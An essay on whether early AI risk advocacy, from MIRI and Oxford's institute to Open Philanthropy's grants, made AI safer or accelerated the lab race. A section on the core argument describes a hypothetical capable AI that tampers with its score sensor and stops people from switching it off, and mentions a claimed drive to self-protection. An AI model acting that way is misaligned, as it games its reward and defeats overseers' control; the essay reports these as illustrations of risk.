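# Did Early Work on AI Risk Make AI Safer or Speed Up the Race?

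## The people, institutes and money behind early work on AI risk

Before 2017, a small number of writers, researchers and donors tried to persuade others that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. They worked mainly through the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the web forum LessWrong, the Future of Life Institute and, towards the end of the period, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. People who know this community well, including some of its members, disagree about whether its work reduced or increased the danger it warned of.

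Few observers dispute the main events. The AI risk community trained researchers, won over wealthy donors and eventually reached governments. Some of the people it inspired, or introduced to investors, went on to found or back DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Observers disagree about how to judge these events. When such a company hires a researcher to make its systems safe, one observer may see a gain for safety, while another sees a company that has become more attractive to staff and investors. Any judgment also depends on a guess about how AI would have developed without the community.

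Two of the institutes have judged their own record. When the Oxford institute closed in April 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote with evident pride that leading AI labs and government agencies now pursue topics that once struggled for a foothold in a single philosophy department. MIRI, in an account of its own history, takes credit for a central role in building the field and then writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". The leading AI companies, which the first institute lists among its successes, are for MIRI the source of the emergency. (MIRI admits to failing, which is a milder charge than having made things worse.)

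### The argument they spread

The case for concern about AI starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such AI is possible, and because human ability is not a ceiling, it could go on to become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly if it can improve its own design. Greater ability would not give it human aims. A system pursues the goal its builders specify, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. Holden Karnofsky gave an example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which explained why Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he ran, was taking up the subject. A program that learns to play Atari games chooses the moves that raise its score. A much more capable learner of the same kind, working outside the game, may find that the surest way to get a high score is to tamper with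 the sensor that reports the score, and then to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. This would be a correct solution to its problem as formally specified.

Karnofsky thought a catastrophe of this sort was likely enough to matter, given the stakes, though not likely overall. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years.

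Parts of the argument are much older than the community. Alan Turing proposed a test for human-level machine intelligence in 1950. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about the consequences of automation in a 1960 article that later readers found close to the community's own thinking. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in 1993. *Timeline of AI safety*, on the reference wiki Timelines, lists no organisation devoted to the problem before 2000. The community added institutions and some new ideas. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, published the paperclip maximiser thought experiment in 2003. In 2008 the computer scientist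 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI, 2000 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. He had spent the previous two years writing plans for a superhuman AI, and the institute's first stated mission was to create one that was "Friendly" and able to improve itself. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he concluded only in the next few years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute went on to do more than any other organisation to spread that warning.

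The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) had little money at first, and for a long time it depended on a few donors. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel offered to match gifts up to $100,000. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, found that three people, including Thiel, had given $323,000 in 2007. The reviewer was surprised, having expected many small donations.

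From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it started with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first took place at Stanford, and later ones alternated between New York and the Bay Area for several years. Admission was free until 2008. By 2010 the event brought in more money than it cost while presenting the institute's ideas to investors, scientists and journalists.

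The Future of Humanity Institute had a more conventional home at Oxford. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's new institute. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats the staff legend that the institute got its funding thanks to a seat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with AI as one worry among several. Anders Sandberg, one of the first hires, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that members took on less relevant research "just to pay the bills". The sums he lists for 2005 to 2016 add up to roughly £4.2 million, about 60 percent of it from Martin's school at Oxford and most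 of the rest from an insurance company and private donors.

The two groups grew together online. In November 2006 the Oxford institute helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky wrote there at length about rationality, and in February 2009 he used those posts to start a forum, LessWrong. The forum dealt mostly with how to reason well, but Yudkowsky's institute also recruited through it, and many of its visiting fellows had first come across the institute there. Several of its larger donors found it through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010.

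Karnofsky, who then worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes, it had four full-time employees, on salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and a changing group of fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. It spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel. Staff named one other important backer, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its argument and had not found one. Karnofsky (2011) accepted much of the argument but doubted the team, and saw few achievements he would call impressive. In May 2012 he published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

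Within a year the organisation had sold the Summit to Singularity University and announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. It took the name MIRI in January 2013. Its spending fell from $1.3 million in 2012 to $0.7 million in 2013, the first year without the conference. Tallinn co-founded a third institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, in 2012. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former Oxford administrator.

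### *Superintelligence* and the large donors, 2014 to 2016

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on the ways humanity might come to ruin, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated a manuscript at a conference his institute held in January 2011, hired two technical researchers on AI safety over the next two years, and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book in public. MIRI contributed substantially to it, and Bostrom was one of MIRI's research advisers, so the views of MIRI and his institute were hardly independent.

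The Future of Life Institute began in the same year. Its founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose interest in the subject owed much to the Singularity Summits. In January 2015 the institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, and within days Musk had put up $10 million for research, according to the Cambridge centre CSER (2015). Tegmark (2015) reported in *And the winners are…* that by July the institute had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals to receive about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy provided $1,186,000 of that money.

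Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority, and said the organisation was devoting more senior staff time to it that year than to any other cause. Its largest AI grant of the year, in August, was $5,555,550 over five years to Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, to open a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) justified the grant chiefly as a way to establish AI safety as a research field. The same month it gave $500,000 to MIRI, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in his post four years earlier. It still had "strong reservations" about the MIRI technical research it had reviewed.

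Seb Farquhar added up funding across the field in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He included organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and tried to record money in the year people spent it rather than the year a donor promised it. The table shows his totals beside the figures MIRI reported to the US tax authorities, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

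| Year | MIRI income | MIRI spending | Whole AI safety field, spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91m | $0.64m | no estimate |
| 2011 | $0.95m | $0.96m | no estimate |
| 2012 | $1.63m | $1.31m | no estimate |
| 2013 | $1.72m | $0.70m | no estimate |
| 2014 | $1.13m | $0.95m | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $1.66m | $1.65m | $3.28m |
| 2016 | $2.36m | $1.76m | $6.56m |

In 2014 MIRI and the Oxford institute did almost all the work on AI safety. Two years later more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on it, and MIRI's share of the spending had dropped from about half to about a quarter. Very few people worked in the field even then. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. The company figures are the least reliable part of the count. Farquhar asked around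 about how much time individuals gave to safety and counted each full-time researcher as $300,000 of spending, so someone who left a charity for a company could raise the total without doing any more work.

Contemporaries gave Bostrom's book much of the credit. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, the investor and blogger Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky complaining in 2014, with some justification, that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on the problem. By 2016, Peter wrote, a MIRI talk was hard to distinguish from one by a researcher with mainstream affiliations. This is one observer's impression. The book, the conference and Musk's gift all came within about a year, while AI itself was improving fast, and the spending figures do not show how much each contributed.

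AI Impacts provisionally estimated investors' equity deals with AI startups at about $5 billion in 2016, or some $760 for every dollar that went to AI safety. The AI risk community had too little money to change the pace of AI by paying for research. If it changed the pace at all, it did so through the people it persuaded and the introductions it made.

### Differential progress

The community judged whether research was worth doing by whether it contributed to differential progress, which means advancing AI safety faster than AI capability. A project that advances both may still leave the world worse off if capability gains more.

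In 2011 Karnofsky asked the institute's staff why it had no patents or commercial products to show for its talent. They replied that their purpose was to see friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, and that publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI "could therefore be dangerous". Karnofsky was unconvinced. He suggested that they could safely release inventions in "benign areas, such as speech recognition and language translation", and earn money and credibility that way. Six years later, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about machine translation, which suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which areas are benign.

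The institute had not always followed the rule. In 2008 it made a grant that helped start OpenCog, a project to write software for general AI. The institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel, ran the project before the institute lost interest.

Most of the community's work was harder to test in this way because it was field-building, which adds people, money, institutions and attention to a subject rather than solving its problems directly. Sandberg describes field-building as convincing other specialists that a topic deserves study, showing that progress on it is possible, and then founding organisations and directing funds towards it. A conference or bestseller on the dangers of AGI reveals no algorithm, so it would have passed the test as the 2011 staff applied it. But it also gives ambitious people the idea that AGI may be within reach and would matter more than anything else they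 could work on. Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this cause. His example was that publicity about AI risk had already contributed to some inaccurate press coverage, and that this might lead to premature regulation.

### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

How responsible the community is for what followed also depends on counterfactual impact and replaceability. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards.

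A hypothetical charity, worried about a forest, persuades the government to build a road so that rangers can get in. The rangers save 500 hectares that loggers would otherwise have felled, but other loggers use the road to clear 100 hectares a year. If the government would have built a road three years later anyway, without rangers, then the charity was highly replaceable as a cause of the road but not at all replaceable as a source of rangers. It only brought the logging forward by three years, so it is responsible for the loss of 300 hectares, not for every tree those loggers ever cut down. With 500 hectares saved, the forest is 200 hectares better off.

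If the government would have waited eight years, the charity is responsible for the loss of 800 hectares, and the forest is 300 hectares worse off. The road, the rangers and the loggers are the same in both versions. Only the date of the government's road differs, and a survey of the forest can't show that date because the government never built it.

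## The view that early AI risk work did more harm than good

In the forest example, the charity did harm if its road opened many years before the government's would have. The harshest critics of the early AI risk community say its warnings did similar harm by making a dangerous technology arrive sooner.

Critics argue that warnings about AGI could lead ambitious people to try to build it. The community taught that AGI may be within reach and that it could be fatal. A listener can accept the first claim but not the second, or accept both and conclude that somebody careful had better build it first. Neither reaction has to be common. If a thousand founders, engineers and investors hear the warning, and 990 of them give money to safety research, change careers or forget about it, the other ten are enough to start a company.

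That company then frightens people who took the warning seriously. It looks to them like the careless rival they had read about, so founding a second laboratory seems responsible, even urgent. Some of those who join the second come to distrust it too, and leave to found a third. On this view, fear of DeepMind gave people a reason to found OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI gave others a reason to found Anthropic, even if everyone involved was honest.

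To show that the early work did more harm than good, a critic has to establish the chain and also show that the lost time mattered more than the researchers, money and public concern the work produced. The two fullest statements of the case are Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay in the magazine Palladium, and Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a post on LessWrong. Both concentrate on the chain, and neither author claims to have shown that the lost time mattered more.

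### Failure by the movement's own standards

Landau-Taylor uses the term "AI Doomers", with an apology for its rudeness, for people who expect advanced AI to destroy humanity. He asks, "Who has accelerated AI development more than the AI Doomers," and compares them to environmentalists whose campaigns against nuclear power led to more coal-burning power stations.

Landau-Taylor's evidence is mostly a list of connections. Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at a Singularity Institute event. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference, months before they helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing the community's ideas about alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He also writes that between 2015 and 2022, leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct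 money and careers to where they do the most good, supported the laboratories' recruiting and invited laboratory heads to speak and hire at its conferences. He says this supplied a substantial share of the laboratories' best researchers but gives no count.

He also argues that the community could not stop any of this because its members agreed on little beyond the need to do something and to slow AI down somehow, and had no means of disciplining one another. Companies could therefore take the researchers and the money, and politicians concerned with lesser risks could take over the phrase "AI safety".

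Landau-Taylor sometimes overstates how closely the network was connected. He describes the Future of Life Institute as an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded and that existed to popularise Yudkowsky's views, but Musk was a far larger early donor to it than Open Philanthropy. The connections are real, but listing them doesn't show how much each one mattered.

In the essay's most damaging passage, Landau-Taylor recalls questioning two leaders of the growing campaign to raise awareness of AI risk in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI at the time. He asked why they expected the campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. Both already knew this "arms race" objection, and both said it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk, and neither seemed to him much interested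 in the question.

This is one critic's memory, twelve years on, of private conversations, but it fits the written record. The reason MIRI's staff gave Karnofsky in 2011 for not publishing shows that they understood how ideas could help the wrong people. They seem to have applied that caution to technical results but not to the campaign itself. Landau-Taylor concedes that his own version of the objection was partly wrong. He had imagined AI safety researchers themselves racing to build AGI before credible foreign projects could, as in the space race, but instead American companies competed for profit.

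He accuses the movement of causing "exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent", but he does not share its fear of that fate. He sees no good argument that AGI is near, and rates the premises of the case for catastrophe from "pretty likely but not proven" down to "very unlikely but not disproven". He also doubts that delay would help. He argues that American institutions have been getting worse at handling hard problems, so if he came to believe AGI was close, he would want it sooner, before they decayed further. If his whole essay is right, the early community did the world no great harm by hurrying AI, and may have done it a favour.

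He expects the movement to make the same mistake again. It convinced technology entrepreneurs that AGI is decisive, and it is now convincing governments, which he thinks will build AGI for their armies.

### Public warnings before the race

Others raised the objection publicly while there was still time to act on it. OpenAI launched in December 2015, promising to publish its research so that no single company would control AI. Within days the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog had many readers in the community, published a post called "Should AI Be Open?" He argued that a careful developer with a lead can use some of that time to work on safety, but that if everyone can read the latest results, the lead disappears and the least careful developer with enough hardware sets the pace.

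OpenAI's founders saw this argument. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent the post to Musk, and Sutskever answered it in an early 2016 email that later became public through Musk's legal dispute with the company. Sutskever accepted that openness could help an unscrupulous developer if AI improved suddenly and safe systems were harder to make than unsafe ones. He proposed that OpenAI "start being less open" as AGI approached. This addressed Alexander's point about publication, but not the broader worry that a second well-funded laboratory would make the first one hurry.

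Ben Hoffman, a writer in the same circles, took up that worry in a 2017 post titled "OpenAI makes humanity less safe". He argued that people had listened to the warnings about superintelligence and responded by hiring excellent researchers to push AI forward. That same year, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI.

The community mostly resisted this criticism. Ngo points to the comments under Hoffman's post as evidence of how strong the resistance was, and says there were very few other discussions of the subject before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Adam Shimi wrote one of them. When Ngo reread it in 2026, he was horrified to find that he had given it the strongest negative vote the forum allows. He thinks he probably did so because he feared it would alienate OpenAI.

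### Ngo and "pessimization"

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw much of what he describes. He thinks alignment researchers, who were supposed to advance safety faster than capability, pushed capability forward more than almost anyone else.

In his account, the trouble began with the test of differential progress itself. At MIRI the test had been a background consideration, but as effective altruists entered the field it became the main way to justify a project. Almost any project could pass, because a researcher had only to imagine that things would go worse without it. People tended to imagine this when their salary, their prestige or a strong wish to matter was at stake. Their colleagues did not challenge them because they disliked accusing anyone of bad faith.

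His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano, who had written on LessWrong since 2010, worked on it at OpenAI with Geoffrey Irving and others as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments and ended with InstructGPT, a language model that followed instructions well. Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to build larger language models. One of his reasons was that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Another team built WebGPT, which could search the internet, and several safety-minded researchers joined because they thought a model that can look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT, which one researcher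 described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", grew out of that work.

The same people and ideas spread to other labs. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and he then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. In its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic set out to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. No such assistant existed, so Anthropic had to build one to have something to align.

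Researchers often defended such work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Ngo replies that this other person was usually another researcher with the same professed motives and the same excuse. If one of them had persuaded the other to take up the work, the defence fails for the two together even if it holds for each alone. In the case of ChatGPT, he calls the result a colossal failure of coordination within one community.

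Ngo is equally critical of arguments from overhang, or unused potential, such as idle chips or unexploited ideas, that could later allow a sudden and dangerous jump. Christiano and others argued that using this potential early would make later progress slower and smoother. Ngo objects that safety-minded people found reasons to speed up one input to AI after another (algorithms, investment, public understanding), each time assuming that a shortage of something else would hold progress back. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him that faster algorithms would reduce an overhang of chips, and Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

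Ngo calls the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization". He does not go as far as saying that the acceleration was bad for the world, which he writes would take "a level of large-scale consequentialist reasoning which I can't do reliably". He is confident, however, that people who pessimize cannot be trusted with great power, and that communities which fail to hold them to account cannot be trusted with it either. This judgement about character and institutions would stand even if faster AI turned out well.

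Some of Ngo's evidence is an insider's testimony against his own past conduct, which deserves weight. Some is hearsay, or inference about motives that nobody can check. After publication, readers produced evidence against one accusation, that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper showing how reliably models improve with scale, and Ngo withdrew it. Most of the events happened after 2016, but they are relevant to the early community because of the people involved. Christiano had come up through its forum, and Shane Legg had given talks on the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind.

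### Objections to Ngo

A reader of Ngo's first post in the series explained the imbalance more simply, arguing that capability was much easier to advance than alignment, especially while systems were weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was always going to tempt some people to race. If so, a poor ratio of safety to capability does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because a better ratio may not have been possible. This weakens the accusation of bad judgement more than the accusation of harm. If warnings reliably lead people to build AGI, they did damage however wisely people issued them, unless silence would have been worse.

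Several readers thought a comparison with silence was missing. One asked what the balance of good and harm would have been with no public work on alignment at all. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, made the point more carefully in a long reply to *What just happened?* This researcher accepted much of the history, agreed that the overhang arguments looked weak in retrospect, and admitted to following the same policy as Christiano, but questioned whether that policy had made things worse.

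The Anthropic researcher thought this was far from obvious. Many of an AI product's most visible flaws are alignment flaws, so any real progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell. The present situation could also be worse. Today's systems could do great damage but mostly don't, they reason in text that people can read, and they are somewhat useful for tasks with no checkable answer. Safety work may have contributed to all of this. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but he attributed most of it to luck and repeated that nobody could reliably evaluate the counterfactual. That also limits his own case, because if nobody can say how things would have gone without the alignment researchers, nobody can say that they left the world worse off.

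The two sides do have data on one narrower question, how much RLHF improved chatbots. Christiano maintains that ChatGPT would have made much the same impression if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversation, without RLHF. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and no RLHF. Beth Barnes, who works on testing AI systems, replied that the small model had learned from the raters' preferences and probably fitted them too closely. The comparison supports the view that RLHF made chatbots much more pleasant to use, though it probably overstates the gain.

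*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a post written before Ngo's retrospective, criticized his term. It argued that ordinary mistakes explain most cases in which activists get the opposite of what they want, and that examining those mistakes directly is more useful than giving them a common name. This seems right about much of the early period. The two leaders in Landau-Taylor's story did not want to start a race and had not thought hard enough about whether they might. The case for a separate term is stronger for the period after 2016, when researchers had careers and money to protect.

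A commenter on Ngo's post accused people who consider acceleration safe of a kind of accounting fraud, in which they take credit for their good effects but assume their bad effects would have happened anyway. Another commenter correctly replied that critics have to apply counterfactuals consistently too. Critics who blame the early community for OpenAI also have to credit it with the safety researchers at OpenAI.

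According to a member of a research group in Prague, in early 2023 the group discussed several ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them room to think before answering, and chose not to write them up. It got no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, while the laboratories that published and built grew rich and famous. Histories of the field seldom record this kind of restraint, so they probably make the community look more reckless than its average member was. The difference in rewards also suggests why its reckless members came to lead it.

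### Regrets, and Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

Landau-Taylor writes that leading figures in the movement have said they regret their part in launching the laboratories, but he names none of them. Yudkowsky has mourned the result. He said in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015," the year OpenAI was founded, and he wrote on Twitter that Musk's launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In these remarks he regrets OpenAI's founding and blames Musk for it, but he does not call the warnings themselves a mistake.

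Ngo complains that almost none of the field's most influential people, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have written an honest account of what they got right and wrong. Christiano has published a review of his work on RLHF, but Ngo finds the review defensive. Irving came closer to an honest account when he left industry for the British government's AI institute. He wrote that safety work inside laboratories also speeds up AI. He added that he still thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

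The most quoted statement that the AI risk community sped up AI development comes from Sam Altman, who saw this as a good thing. In February 2023 he posted on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

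Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky was one of his fiercest critics, and thanking him for what he most wanted to prevent was a good way to taunt him. The post also suited OpenAI, since it traced the company's founding to concern for safety and assigned part of the responsibility to its best-known opponent. Altman's claims are not equally reliable. He helped found OpenAI, so he has direct knowledge of what motivated its founders, though he was writing years later. His claim about DeepMind was secondhand, but it matches Landau-Taylor's account of how Thiel came to invest. His ranking is only an opinion, as he said himself, and it places a writer above the engineers who made the systems work. The founders' messages to one another in 2015 are better evidence of why they started the company, because they did not yet have a critic to provoke.

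## The view that early AI risk work did more good than harm

Defenders of the early AI risk community rarely deny that its work helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that the same work also produced many of the people now trying to make AI safe, and that a fair judgment has to count both.

### Counting harms and benefits by the same rule

In March 2026 the two sides argued in the comments under a LessWrong post. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) had urged people in safety research and policy to consider recruiting others instead. Its author, Asya Bergal, works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 for field-building, which she calls capacity-building. A reader objected that, loosely speaking, such work had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those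 counted, its effect had "probably been strongly net negative to date".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly has to do the same for the benefits. The community has a long public record of worrying about these dangers, and people who want to know what to do about AI now draw on it. Habryka thought this possibly outweighed the harm the three companies did by speeding AI up. Bergal agreed, and said her intuition was that the world would be worse off without the movement.

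Defenders of this view appeal to symmetric accounting, which means counting the field's indirect benefits by the same rule as its indirect harms. A critic who blames a forest charity for every tree loggers reached by a road it built must also credit it with every tree firefighters reached the same way, even if the charity never thought about fires.

Symmetric accounting rules out some bad arguments, but it doesn't settle whether the total is positive. Habryka himself called a strongly negative verdict "pretty plausible", though not obvious. The answer depends on how much of the good and the harm would have happened anyway. Other people had reasons to start AI companies, which can make their founders rich, while in 2011 MIRI's staff were warning about AI for as little as $36,000 a year. If others were more likely to have started the companies than to have given the warnings, symmetric accounting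 favours the community. But the warnings were partly replaceable too, since films had for decades shown machines turning on people, and companies have commercial reasons to fix AI that misbehaves.

Bergal's evidence on the benefits is a 2023 survey by her team of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, 60 percent named a programme or organisation that her team funded, 11 percent named Yudkowsky's writing and 4 percent named Bostrom's. Bergal warns that the sample was haphazard, that some respondents came through the recruiting organisations themselves, and that they knew who was asking. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, relies on the same survey in *AI safety fieldbuilding*. It attributes part of the field's growth to the boom in language models, but doubts that the field would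 have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. The charity is hardly neutral, since respondents named it more often than anything except university groups. The survey also can't show whether respondents would have entered the field by another route.

The same person's career can be used as evidence for either side. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Neel Nanda found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which he read at 14, and gave up a likely career in finance for safety research. He went to Anthropic and is now at Google DeepMind. Bergal counts Nanda as a gain, but a critic could say that every researcher like him makes those companies more respectable.

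Habryka thinks different kinds of field-building should be judged separately. He expects work to do harm if it funnels people into places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or become powerful themselves, and to do good if it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. He thinks a lot of field-building undermines what the best of it achieved. His own forum is the second kind of work. But in 2023 he explained in *Shutting down the Lightcone offices* that he was closing a workspace he had built for the community, partly because running it might have been harmful. He saw the broader movement as too willing to deceive people for the sake of its plans. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud and whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, seemed to him an extreme case of this common fault.

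The distinction is useful but hard to apply to the period before 2017. Speakers at the Singularity Summit explained AI risk to the public, and technologists also met investors there. People learned to reason about AGI on LessWrong, and some of them went to work on building it.

Another commenter tried to address this leakage with arithmetic. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI capability and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one. This looks like differential progress, but the 500 extra capability researchers also bring AGI closer, which the ratio doesn't show. The programme under discussion, a research fellowship called MATS, did far better than this example. According to its own survey, 78 percent of its alumni worked on alignment and 1.4 percent on capability. But MATS started long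 after 2016, and nobody has comparable figures for the people whom the early writers drew to the subject.

The LessWrong user evalu, in *evalu's Shortform* (2026), argued that the early writers' great contribution was to tie AI safety to careful reasoning, a benefit that counts of researchers don't capture. Evalu thought somebody else would eventually have taken up the subject, but that their movement might have attracted clever people and then wasted them on whatever ideas spread most easily, or on avoiding quarrels with allies. One reader replied that most subcultures think they are unusually virtuous, so members should discount the feeling. Another was briefly confused, because the description of the bad alternative seemed to fit the researchers who now work for AI companies. Ngo's account of how safety researchers talked themselves into capability work supports that second reply. The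 early writers did encourage people to argue carefully, but many of those people still found arguments for joining the race.

People who think the early work did more good than harm vary widely in how confident they are. Bergal's best guess is that work on catastrophic risk has been "very positive on net", even after counting the damage done by FTX's founder. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, told her that field-building had probably left the world in a much better position. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Elias Schmied (2026) put the chance that AI safety had done more good than harm at about 60 percent, a figure he held very loosely. He quoted Karnofsky, who now thinks that people always overestimate how reliably good their actions are and that on full reflection the odds would shrink towards "50+ε%".

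### What the community foresaw

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was dismayed that most people there wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for Vox complaining that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In 2026 he withdrew the complaint, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

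He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Those institutions were worse at prediction than he thought, or less interested in it. A small group reasoning largely from first principles made better predictions before OpenAI or the transformer existed. He met Chris Olah, who went on to found the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. He concludes that the people who worried about AI early deserve much more trust when they make other strange predictions.

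Their specific forecasts are a mixed lot.

| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a runaway "Singularity" by 2021 | 1996 | Did not happen |
| Bostrom: a program might beat the world's best Go player in about a decade | 2014 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best, in 2016 |
| Karnofsky: at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years | 2016 | Open until 2036 |
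| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy: transformative AI most likely around the 2050s | 2020 | Open, but now looks late |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI: $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 | 2024 | On track for $650–700 billion when Matthews wrote |
| *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario: very fast progress during 2025 | 2025 | About 65 percent of the predicted pace |

The 1996 forecast comes from Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous sceptics' list of failed predictions. The last result comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which the team behind the scenario graded its own predictions. Some forecasts were too early and others too late. Cotra's estimate was the community's most elaborate attempt to forecast a date, and readers on Scott Alexander's blog have tried to explain why it was so late. One commenter in *Mis-estimating one parameter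 can ruin the whole project* suspected social pressure but admitted that this was hard to prove.

Short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 forecasters. Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, another forecaster Matthews trusts, came fourteenth. Both expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. But these forecasts were made at the end of 2024, when anyone could use a chatbot, so they are weak evidence that people in 2010 could foresee AI's progress. Matthews's better evidence is that people who could have done something else bet their careers on AI when most experts thought the idea silly.

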